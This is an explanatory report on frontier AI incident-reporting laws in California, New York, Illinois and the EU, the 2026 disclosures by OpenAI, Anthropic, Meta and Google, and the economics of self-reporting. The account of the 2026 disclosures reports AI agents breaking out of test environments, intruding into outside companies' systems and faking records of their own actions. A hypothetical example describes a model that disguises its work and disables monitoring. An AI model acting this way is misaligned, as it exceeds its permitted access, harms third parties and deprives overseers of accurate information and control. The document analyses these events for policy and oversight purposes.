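# Balancing punishment and cooperation in enforcement of frontier AI safety rules

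## What do frontier AI safety rules require, and what can happen to a developer that breaks them?

Frontier AI safety laws apply to companies that train the most capable AI models. The European Union and California have such laws in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Broadly, they require a company to set out how it manages the risk of a catastrophe and to tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong. The company holds much of the evidence about a dangerous event, which sometimes concerns models that nobody outside has seen, so the regulator usually learns of the event only if the company reports it. That report can then become evidence against the company. Companies have reason to keep quiet if the regulator punishes every one that comes forward, but little reason to follow the rules if it punishes none.

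An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or serious danger, whether or not anyone broke a rule. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A violation is a breach of a legal duty. A developer that publishes a mandatory document two months late has committed a violation, even if there was no incident. If a model hurts someone even though its developer took every precaution the law requires, that is an incident but may not be a violation, so a report of an incident does not by itself show that the developer broke the law.

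### Who must report, to whom and how fast

California was the first state to adopt frontier AI safety rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, responds to incidents, controls its own staff's use of unreleased models, and protects its model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy of the model).

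Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The office's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and the public can file confidentially. The deadlines and the penalty were unchanged in July 2026, when the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) summarized the duties in effect.

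The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows the Californian text closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. That period starts when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, whereas California's starts when the incident is discovered. A company in New York therefore can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion. Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

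Illinois came third, in July 2026, with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It too requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and the report goes to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the main novelty as an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other US law yet requires of these companies. The audit and framework requirements both begin in 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

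The European Union's AI Act covers more models. Its Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. A Code of Practice sets out these duties in more detail. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation nonprofit METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.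 Meta declined to sign, and companies that don't sign must show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act.

| Law | Report goes to | Deadline | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 2027 |
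| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with Code of Practice | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

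The American maximum fines are low for companies of this size. California's legislators cut theirs from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was in the legislature, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York first set its maximum at $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation, then amended the law and cut both figures by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company with revenue of $500 million, just enough to count as large, would lose 0.2% of a year's revenue by paying the Californian maximum once, and a bigger company would lose a smaller share. Under Article 101 of the EU Act, a company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million, or 3% of its turnover.

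The Californian figure is a little uncertain because it applies "per violation", and the penalty provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, has no rule for counting violations. A company that ignored one of its own commitments every day for a month might have committed one violation or thirty. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law without owing a civil penalty under it. The New York and Illinois laws have the same mismatch.

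### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three state laws share one definition, almost to the word. It has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come true. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
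3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the state laws, only the fourth category can apply before harm occurs, so a developer need not report a near miss that falls outside it, even one that almost killed people. The theft of even the most capable model's weights would not trigger the first category until somebody was hurt. In Europe, by contrast, the theft of weights is itself a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory of the Code must report within five days. The state laws' 24-hour rule does not cover these cases either, since it applies only to an event that already counts as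 a critical safety incident.

That category is hard to apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply its elements to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Whether the agents deceived their developer depends on facts that were not public. The autonomous break-in was alarming, but it did little financial damage and injured nobody, so it fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Their deeper objection is that a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has materially increased, until someone has investigated, and prompting that investigation is a major purpose of incident reports.

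The definition was narrowed deliberately. The committee's analysis of SB 53 lists, among the changes meant to answer the bill's opponents, a reduction of some incident categories to those that actually result in harm. A narrow definition spares companies from reporting every unusual model behavior and a small state office from reading those reports. Arnold and Llerena reply that a report consisting of a date and a few sentences takes so little work that the category could be much wider, with narrow definitions kept for the more burdensome disclosures. This seems right on the current text, because the threshold would suit a law that required a full investigation file, and these laws require only a short report.

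### What the laws punish

A developer might face punishment for the conduct that led to an incident, for failing to report the incident, or for breaking its own published framework. The state laws treat these three cases very differently.

California can penalize a large developer for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its framework. New York penalizes the same violations, and Illinois adds failure to undergo the required audit. None of the three states lists causing an incident as a violation. Someone injured by a model would have to seek a remedy under ordinary law. The New York and Illinois statutes preserve existing rights and remedies but do not let private citizens sue over a breach of the statute itself.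 EU law is stricter, because unsafe conduct can be a violation even if the company reports every incident on time. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk, and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that breaches this duty intentionally or negligently.

In the American states, then, the framework clause comes closest to penalizing unsafe conduct. It legally binds a company to promises that the company writes itself. According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for those promises. New York requires somewhat more, since frameworks there must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, but the developer still decides the substance. Awkwardly, a company that promises precise safeguards gives the attorney general more to enforce than one that promises "appropriate measures".

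An honest incident report can expose this kind of breach to the state. Suppose a large developer's framework promises that a second AI system will monitor every internal run of its most capable model, and that an engineer will review each alarm within an hour. One Saturday the model disguises what it is doing, switches off part of the monitoring and works unobserved until Monday. Nobody is hurt, but the company decides that the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, so it must report the incident. To explain why the incident qualifies, the company has to write that the model subverted its monitoring during internal use. The attorney general can compare that statement with the public framework and ask who was reviewing the alarms. If alarms went off on Saturday and no engineer looked at them until Monday, the company has broken its framework.

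How quickly that happens depends on which office receives the report. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Illinois sends the report straight to that office. New York's reporting office must consider passing it on. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may share it with "appropriate state agencies", according to the text of the reporting section on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. All three states exempt the reports from public records laws, but this doesn't keep them from the attorney general. Under the European Code, signatories must report much more than a short statement, which gives a regulator looking for a violation a very good starting point. Kodama and Chen note that these reports must include an analysis of root causes and the chain of events, with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report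 within 60 days after that.

Staying silent is also risky. In the example, silence would have been a second violation, with a second penalty of up to $1 million. Staff might also have revealed the matter, since California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against safety staff who take evidence of a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general. But the state can penalize silence only if it finds out, and a company that comes forward has no guarantee of better treatment. None of the three penalty clauses provides for reporting credit, meaning a reduction or waiver of a penalty because the company reported the matter itself. Each clause ties the amount to the severity of the violation, and any leniency for reporting depends on how the attorney general chooses to use the power to sue.

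Companies have even less incentive to report most near misses. If the model in the example had not tried to deceive anyone and had simply slipped through a gap in the monitoring, the event would probably fall outside all four categories, so the company could lawfully keep it to itself. Telling the regulator anyway would be voluntary, and could still reveal that nobody was reviewing the alarms.

### Federal law

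As of December 2026, no federal statute requires frontier developers to report safety incidents. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins.

Members of Congress have proposed several rules for frontier AI. On June 4, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A House bill introduced three weeks later would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities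 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Because this duty would depend on what a model can do, it could apply before any incident occurred. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes another House bill, H.R. 9925, as possibly the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

None of this had got far by the autumn. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits. Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe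 models*). This draft too would override state AI laws.

For incident reporting, the override of state law matters as much as the new duties. The state laws already let a developer satisfy the reporting duty by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent. Failing the federal standard then counts as a violation of state law. A federal law that displaced the state duties without an equivalent would leave American regulators with less information than they are due to receive from January. Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

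## What followed when AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026?

In July 2026, a little over six months after California's SB 53 began requiring incident reports, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI then announced that its own models had done it. The incident did not come to light through a report under SB 53. By mid-November, California was suing OpenAI. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar intrusions within about two months. These are among the first real cases of frontier developers coming forward, and other companies will have noticed how the authorities treated them.

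### The Hugging Face case

On July 16, Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems earlier that week. The company's security team had found and stopped the intrusion, and the company had told law enforcement. It did not know which model had powered the agent.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's late-August technical report, its monitoring flagged odd activity in its research network on July 19. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and the two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same event. On July 21, eight days after the break-in ended, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models, including one it never meant to release,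 were responsible.

The announcement left out many details. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was answering journalists' questions by saying the investigation was ongoing. On July 28, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also entered four accounts on four other online services.

On August 3, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. All were Republicans (Whitford, 2026, *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*). They asked the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it could show that it could run them safely. In *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), the Iowa Attorney General's Office, which led the group, accused OpenAI of playing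 down the breach and said that the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. When Snow spoke, there was little public evidence on whether the agents had deceived the developer, which is one element of the legal definition. Sixteen days later, outside investigators reported that some agents had faked records of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely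 seemed to want to deceive humans, so the new evidence does not clearly overturn Snow's answer.

The stricter European duty is a separate matter, and any report that OpenAI made under it would not have been public.

On August 24, Alabama went further than a letter and issued a subpoena. The state's Attorney General's Office said it wanted to know whether OpenAI had violated Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

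Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that this lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face break-in. In early December, the case was less than three weeks old, and it was too early to tell what OpenAI would pay, if anything.

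These actions rest on legal grounds that are older and more general than any AI safety law. Alabama is relying on consumer protection law. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes California's case as one about public nuisance and deceptive safety claims. The view that SB 53 required no report therefore gave OpenAI very little protection. Most of what OpenAI stands to lose is collateral cost, meaning what a company loses when an incident becomes known, apart from the regulator's fine. Bonta's office also enforces SB 53, so a developer deciding whether to send California a report can now see what that office did about an incident that nobody had to report.

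### The other disclosures

OpenAI had disclosed a smaller incident on July 20, the day before its statement about Hugging Face. It had paused another unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and identified three in which its Claude models had entered the systems of outside organizations, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic published these cases on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. By September 9 it had added a fourth, which it discussed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

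Meta disclosed a similar intrusion within days of OpenAI's. In September, Google confirmed that its models had entered three companies' systems, according to *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026). KQED had warned in July that silence from Google, Meta and others did not prove they had nothing to disclose, and Meta's and Google's later disclosures supported that warning.

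Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. Mission Local, which relays the Reuters report, adds that SB 53 did not cover this incident or those at Anthropic and Meta.

| Incident | Who brought it to light | When | Report due under SB 53? | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | July 16 and 21, within 8 days of its end | No, according to the state's emergency office | Letter from 15 states; subpoenas from Alabama and California; California lawsuit |
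| OpenAI model posts to GitHub | OpenAI | July 20 | Apparently not | No separate action known |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May | Reuters | Three to four months later | No | No separate action known |
| Anthropic models enter outside systems, four cases | Anthropic, the first three through a review of past tests | July 30 to September 9 | No for the first three; probably not for the fourth | Attention from California's attorney general |
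| Meta model enters another company's systems | Meta | Within days of OpenAI's statement | No | None known |
| Google models enter three companies' systems | Google confirmed it | September | Probably not | None known |

### What the outside investigators could not examine

After the break-in, OpenAI took the unusual step of letting outsiders study it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They received about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and took no payment. Greenblatt calls this an excellent precedent.

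The investigation was also narrow. The agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. Mission Local gives the permitted period as June 26 to July 13, and Greenblatt says that virtually all the data came from the last week of that period. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published, and they did not check its claims.

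An enforcer would ask the excluded questions first, because they concern what the company knew and what it did about it. OpenAI answers some of them in its report. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Another alert on July 5 led responders to an internal server that the agents had taken over. The responders shut it down, and testing resumed on July 7, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

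Greg Casar, a member of Congress, sent OpenAI a list of questions on August 10. In a second letter, on September 2, Casar (2026) objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs. He also complained that OpenAI, in its answer, had not named any government agency with which it had shared information. But KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg in July that the company was in touch with law enforcement.

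The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for investigators to be able to search a developer's training data to see how often similar incidents have happened. The July agreement covered too short a period to answer that question. Voluntary access is still much better than none, but the company chooses the questions and has a strong reason to leave out those that bear on its own liability.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

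On August 21, three days before Alabama's subpoena, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to better protect the whole development process against models that get around internal security. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that no other major laboratory had asked for changes to the law, and that Hugging Face's chief executive had called 18 days earlier for mandatory disclosure of such hacks.

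OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and some were skeptical of its change in position. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura argued that the new duties would burden smaller rivals most, but conceded that they might still be necessary. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, a regular critic of OpenAI, welcomed the specific request.

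The request's wording matters more than its motive. OpenAI wants developers to watch for serious incidents that could bypass a third party's security controls and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description, but the events of late June and early July largely do not, because the agents were then attacking OpenAI's own server. A reporting duty with the same definition would have required a report to California about the break-in, which Hugging Face had already announced, but probably not about the earlier alerts. California's legislative session was then in its last days, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act on the request before the session closed.

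### Did OpenAI pay for its candor?

In July, before any attorney general had written to OpenAI, Arnold and Llerena argued that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face greater scrutiny than those that cooperate less. The events that followed look much like what they predicted. OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the incident and published a long technical account, and it now faces a lawsuit. Casar's second letter cites the May 26 breach and the alerts of June 27 and July 5, dates that appear in OpenAI's report. Those dates are also useful to anyone trying to prove that the company tested its models "knowingly" without adequate monitoring. Anthropic searched for its own incidents and published them, and on September 30 Bonta said that his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Cheng, 2026, in *Rob Bonta*).

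A less flattering account of the same events is that OpenAI had little choice but to disclose its role. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and reported it to law enforcement. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, says that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the threat was over. OpenAI first said that its own security team had discovered the activity, but according to its later report, the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and concerned different activity inside OpenAI's network. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the address of an OpenAI server, so the company might well have traced the attack to OpenAI without any confession. A regulator that rewarded OpenAI for revealing its role would have rewarded it for information that the regulator had a good chance of getting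 anyway.

OpenAI's quickest disclosure of a serious intrusion came after somebody else had already found the damage. It was slower to disclose incidents that no victim had announced. At a security conference on August 6, it discussed the May activity on its internal server, more than ten weeks after its staff first noticed agents getting onto the internet. It had said nothing publicly about the German website when Reuters reported it. OpenAI may not have been concealing these incidents. It says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications in early July, so they may not have known what there was to disclose.

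Forced disclosure explains the July 21 statement better than candor does, though OpenAI deserves some credit for speed, since it could have told Hugging Face privately and let its lawyers take a month over the rest. Forced disclosure explains the later material less well. Nobody had compelled OpenAI to admit that staff let a test continue after an alert, which is the sort of fact that regulators most want and plaintiffs can most easily use. Saying less would also have been risky, because the attorneys general who wrote on August 3 were complaining about vagueness.

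Anthropic volunteered incidents nobody had asked about, and the subpoenas and the lawsuit described above are all aimed at OpenAI. If officials were punishing disclosure as such, Anthropic should have fared about as badly. But the two companies differ in too many other ways for this to prove much. The Hugging Face break-in was the first incident to become public, involved hundreds of agents, and followed several internal warnings, so officials may have gone after the worst case.

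### Did disclosures slow down afterwards?

Developers kept disclosing incidents for a while after August 3, which suggests that the official response didn't immediately deter them. OpenAI gave its conference talk on August 6 and published its technical report in the same week as Alabama's subpoena. Google's cases and Anthropic's fourth became public in September. But the table above has no entry after September, which is when California opened its formal investigation and served its subpoena. The timing could mean that California's actions deterred disclosure, but it doesn't prove it.

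Several other things would produce the same gap. Anthropic's first three cases came from a review of old tests, which would find fewer cases once the backlog was cleared. Developers also had fewer chances to cause an incident. OpenAI put strict controls on its research systems, which slowed its work somewhat, and it stopped one kind of training on its upcoming models for two weeks. There is also little earlier data for comparison, because developers had disclosed very few such events before July.

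The cases are few and not independent. They come from four companies, and Anthropic's review was a response to OpenAI's announcement, so the cluster in late July and August may reflect one event more than a general willingness to disclose. By early December, companies had had less than three weeks to react to the lawsuit, the harshest official step.

More cases of the same kind would not fix this, because incidents that companies hide never enter the count. Disclosures can fall because fewer incidents are happening or because companies are hiding more of them, and only someone with inside access to the companies could tell which. Casar asked OpenAI how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorized limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. Those two numbers would help, but on September 2 he listed the question among those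 still unanswered.

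## When does a company gain by reporting its own incident?

A developer that finds an incident nobody else has noticed can report it and accept the consequences, or stay silent and hope nobody finds out. Economists have studied this choice since the 1980s, mostly for polluters. Their basic model implies fairly poor prospects for self-reporting in frontier AI, because a developer may have more to fear from lawsuits and lost customers than from the regulator's fine.

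### The expected fine

In his 1968 work on crime, the economist Gary Becker treated a penalty as a gamble. A company that breaks a rule and keeps quiet pays a fine *F* if the regulator finds out and nothing if it doesn't. The detection probability *p* is the chance that the regulator learns of a matter the company did not report, so the company's average loss is *pF*. With a fine of $1 million and a one-in-five chance of detection, the average loss is $200,000. A company that cares only about averages will spend at most that much on avoiding the violation.

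A regulator that catches few offenders has to fine them more heavily. Cohen (1998), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*, a review of the field, gives Becker's rule that the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. A violation that does $1 million of harm and has a one-in-five chance of detection should therefore carry a fine of $5 million. Taken literally, the argument implies that the cheapest policy is a huge fine with hardly any inspection, because inspections cost money and raising a fine costs the state almost nothing. Cohen notes that risk aversion, insolvency and fairness rule this out, so regulators still have to pay for a good deal of monitoring.

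### How large should the discount be?

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, gave the offender another option. It may report its own violation and pay a smaller fine *f* for certain. It gains by doing so if

*f* ≤ *pF*

In the example, a company will report if the reporting fine is $200,000 or slightly less. Deterrence doesn't change, because a violation still costs the company about $200,000 on average, whether or not it reports. A company will still prevent a violation if doing so costs $150,000, but not if it costs $300,000. The regulator no longer has to examine companies that report, but it must keep examining the others at the same rate, because the offer works only if *p* stays the same. Risk-averse companies also gain, because they exchange a one-in-five chance of losing $1 million for a fine they can plan for.

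Kaplow and Shavell write mostly about harmful acts, but they show that the argument also covers accidents, where a firm takes precautions and reports a discharge if one happens anyway. An AI developer's position is closer to the accident case.

The discount this calls for is *F*(1 − *p*), or 80% off in the example. Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual discounts were often far too small, given how unlikely punishment was for those who kept quiet. They would also shrink the discount as evidence builds up, so somebody who confesses just after a crime, when the police have little evidence, would get a much larger discount than somebody who confesses once the police have a case. By that standard, OpenAI would have received a small discount for its statement about Hugging Face, and Anthropic a much larger one for searching through its own old tests.

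Increasing the discount beyond *F*(1 − *p*) does not make this company more likely to report, and it weakens the incentive to prevent the violation. Once *f* drops below *pF*, the company saves money by reporting, so a violation costs it only *f*. If the regulator waives the fine altogether, a company that plans to report has no financial reason to spend even $50,000 on prevention.

In *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, Stafford (2005) works out which companies would stop complying if self-reported violations drew a reduced fine. For these companies, compliance costs less than the fine they used to expect, but more than auditing themselves and paying the reduced fine. For example, if compliance costs $120,000 a year and the expected fine for not complying is $200,000, a company complies. If it can instead run a $30,000 audit and report its violation for a $50,000 fine, breaking the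 rule costs only $80,000, so it stops complying. Guerrero and Innes found a similar pattern among American states, where limited immunity for self-reported violations tended to reduce toxic pollution and sweeping immunity raised it.

Livernois and McKenna (1996) found, by contrast, that under plausible conditions lower fines for non-compliance produce more compliance when firms must report on themselves and the regulator has enforcement power. Cohen's explanation is that lower fines lead firms to tell the regulator honestly when they are breaking the rules. This explanation is most persuasive for a continuing breach, such as an unstaffed alarm system, because a regulator that learns of it can order the company to fix it. It is much less persuasive for a single event that is over by the time the report arrives.

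### Adding the cost of publicity

So far the company has had only the regulator's fine to worry about. Let *K* be the collateral cost, which falls on it whenever the incident becomes public. Assume for now that an incident the regulator detects also becomes public. A company that keeps quiet then expects to lose *p*(*F* + *K*). A company whose report becomes public pays *f* and *K* for certain, so it reports only if

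*f* + *K* ≤ *p*(*F* + *K*)

A company might face a fine of $1 million, a collateral cost of $5 million and a detection probability of 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real developer. The expected cost of staying silent is 0.2 × $6 million, or $1.2 million. Reporting costs at least $5 million, even if the regulator waives the fine. The company stays silent however large the reporting credit, because the regulator can remove only the $1 million fine and not the collateral cost.

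A regulator that wants a public report in this case has to make silence more expensive. If reported incidents carry no fine, it could either raise the detection probability above *K*/(*F* + *K*), about 0.83, or add a concealment penalty to the ordinary fine when a hidden incident comes to light. At *p* = 0.2, that penalty must be at least $19 million, since 0.2 × ($6 million + $19 million) = $5 million.

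| Detection probability | Expected loss from silence | Smallest extra penalty that makes a public report pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.6 million | $44 million |
| 0.2 | $1.2 million | $19 million |
| 0.5 | $3.0 million | $4 million |
| 0.8 | $4.8 million | $0.25 million |
| 0.9 | $5.4 million | None |

Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% cuts the required penalty from $44 million to $4 million, so a regulator with low statutory caps on fines should probably focus on detecting concealed incidents. Customers and juries may also supply some of the extra penalty. If they treat a cover-up as worse than the incident, so that a concealed incident costs the company $24 million rather than $5 million in collateral damage when it surfaces, the company will report without any special fine for concealment.

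If the report is confidential, the company pays only *f*, so it gains by reporting whenever *f* is at most *p*(*F* + *K*), or $1.2 million. It would therefore pay more than the full ordinary fine in private to avoid a one-in-five risk of exposure.

That result depends on the report staying confidential. Suppose a journalist or an injured customer has the same one-in-five chance of exposing the incident whether or not the company has reported it. The company then faces $1 million of expected collateral cost either way, and will report only if the reporting fine is $200,000 or less, which is Kaplow and Shavell's original condition. The fine can also reveal the incident, since state attorneys general have to sue for it and lawsuits are normally public.

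Confidentiality also weakens deterrence. Without confidential reporting, an incident cost the company $1.2 million on average, including $1 million from the risk of publicity. A confidential report with a $200,000 fine removes five-sixths of the company's financial reason to prevent incidents. To leave deterrence unchanged, the regulator would have to charge $1.2 million, which is more than the ordinary fine. A regulator that offers confidentiality therefore gives up some deterrence in exchange for information, which makes sense only if it uses the information to prevent later incidents.

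The condition fits some of what happened in 2026. By July 21 OpenAI was unlikely to escape detection over Hugging Face, and as *p* approaches 1 a company gains by reporting even for a tiny discount. OpenAI said nothing publicly about the German website, where exposure may have looked much less likely. Anthropic's unprompted disclosures fit less well. The company may have thought detection more likely after OpenAI's announcement gave victims a reason to check their records. Or it may have expected little collateral damage while attention was on a worse case. It may instead have valued a reputation for candor, which would make its *K* smaller than the lawsuits alone suggest.

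### Looking, reporting and fixing

A company can report only the problems it has found. It decides separately whether to look for problems, report them and fix them, and a policy that improves one of these decisions can make another worse.

A company that looks for its own violations makes itself more likely to be caught, because an internal investigation leaves behind documents and informed employees. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) introduce this problem in *Environmental Self-Auditing* with the case of the Coors Brewing Company. During an expensive review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, Coors discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. It disclosed the results, and the state's health department sought more than $1 million in fines for violations the department would never have known about otherwise.

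In one of their examples, the regulator has a 15% chance of detecting a problem if the company has not investigated and a 30% chance if it has. To illustrate with added amounts, if the problem does $3 million of harm and the regulator sets the fine at $10 million, a company that knows about the problem expects to pay $3 million (30% of $10 million) for leaving it alone. The expected fine equals the harm, so the company will make any repair that costs less than the harm. If the repair costs $2 million, a company that looks will find the problem and spend the $2 million, while a company that never looks expects to lose only $1.5 million (15% of $10 million). Not looking is therefore cheaper for the company, even though looking and fixing would have left society $1 million better off, before the cost of the search.

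A company has even less reason to look for a problem when the repair is expensive. If the repair costs $4 million, a company that looks will leave the problem unfixed, and looking will only have raised its expected fine from $1.5 million to $3 million.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's ideal remedy is to fine companies less if they investigated, whether or not they disclosed or fixed what they found. With the same numbers, the fine would be $10 million for a company that had looked and $20 million for one that hadn't. Both would then expect to pay $3 million for an unfixed problem, so looking would no longer carry a penalty. But a regulator can rarely see how hard a company looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose relying on things it can see.

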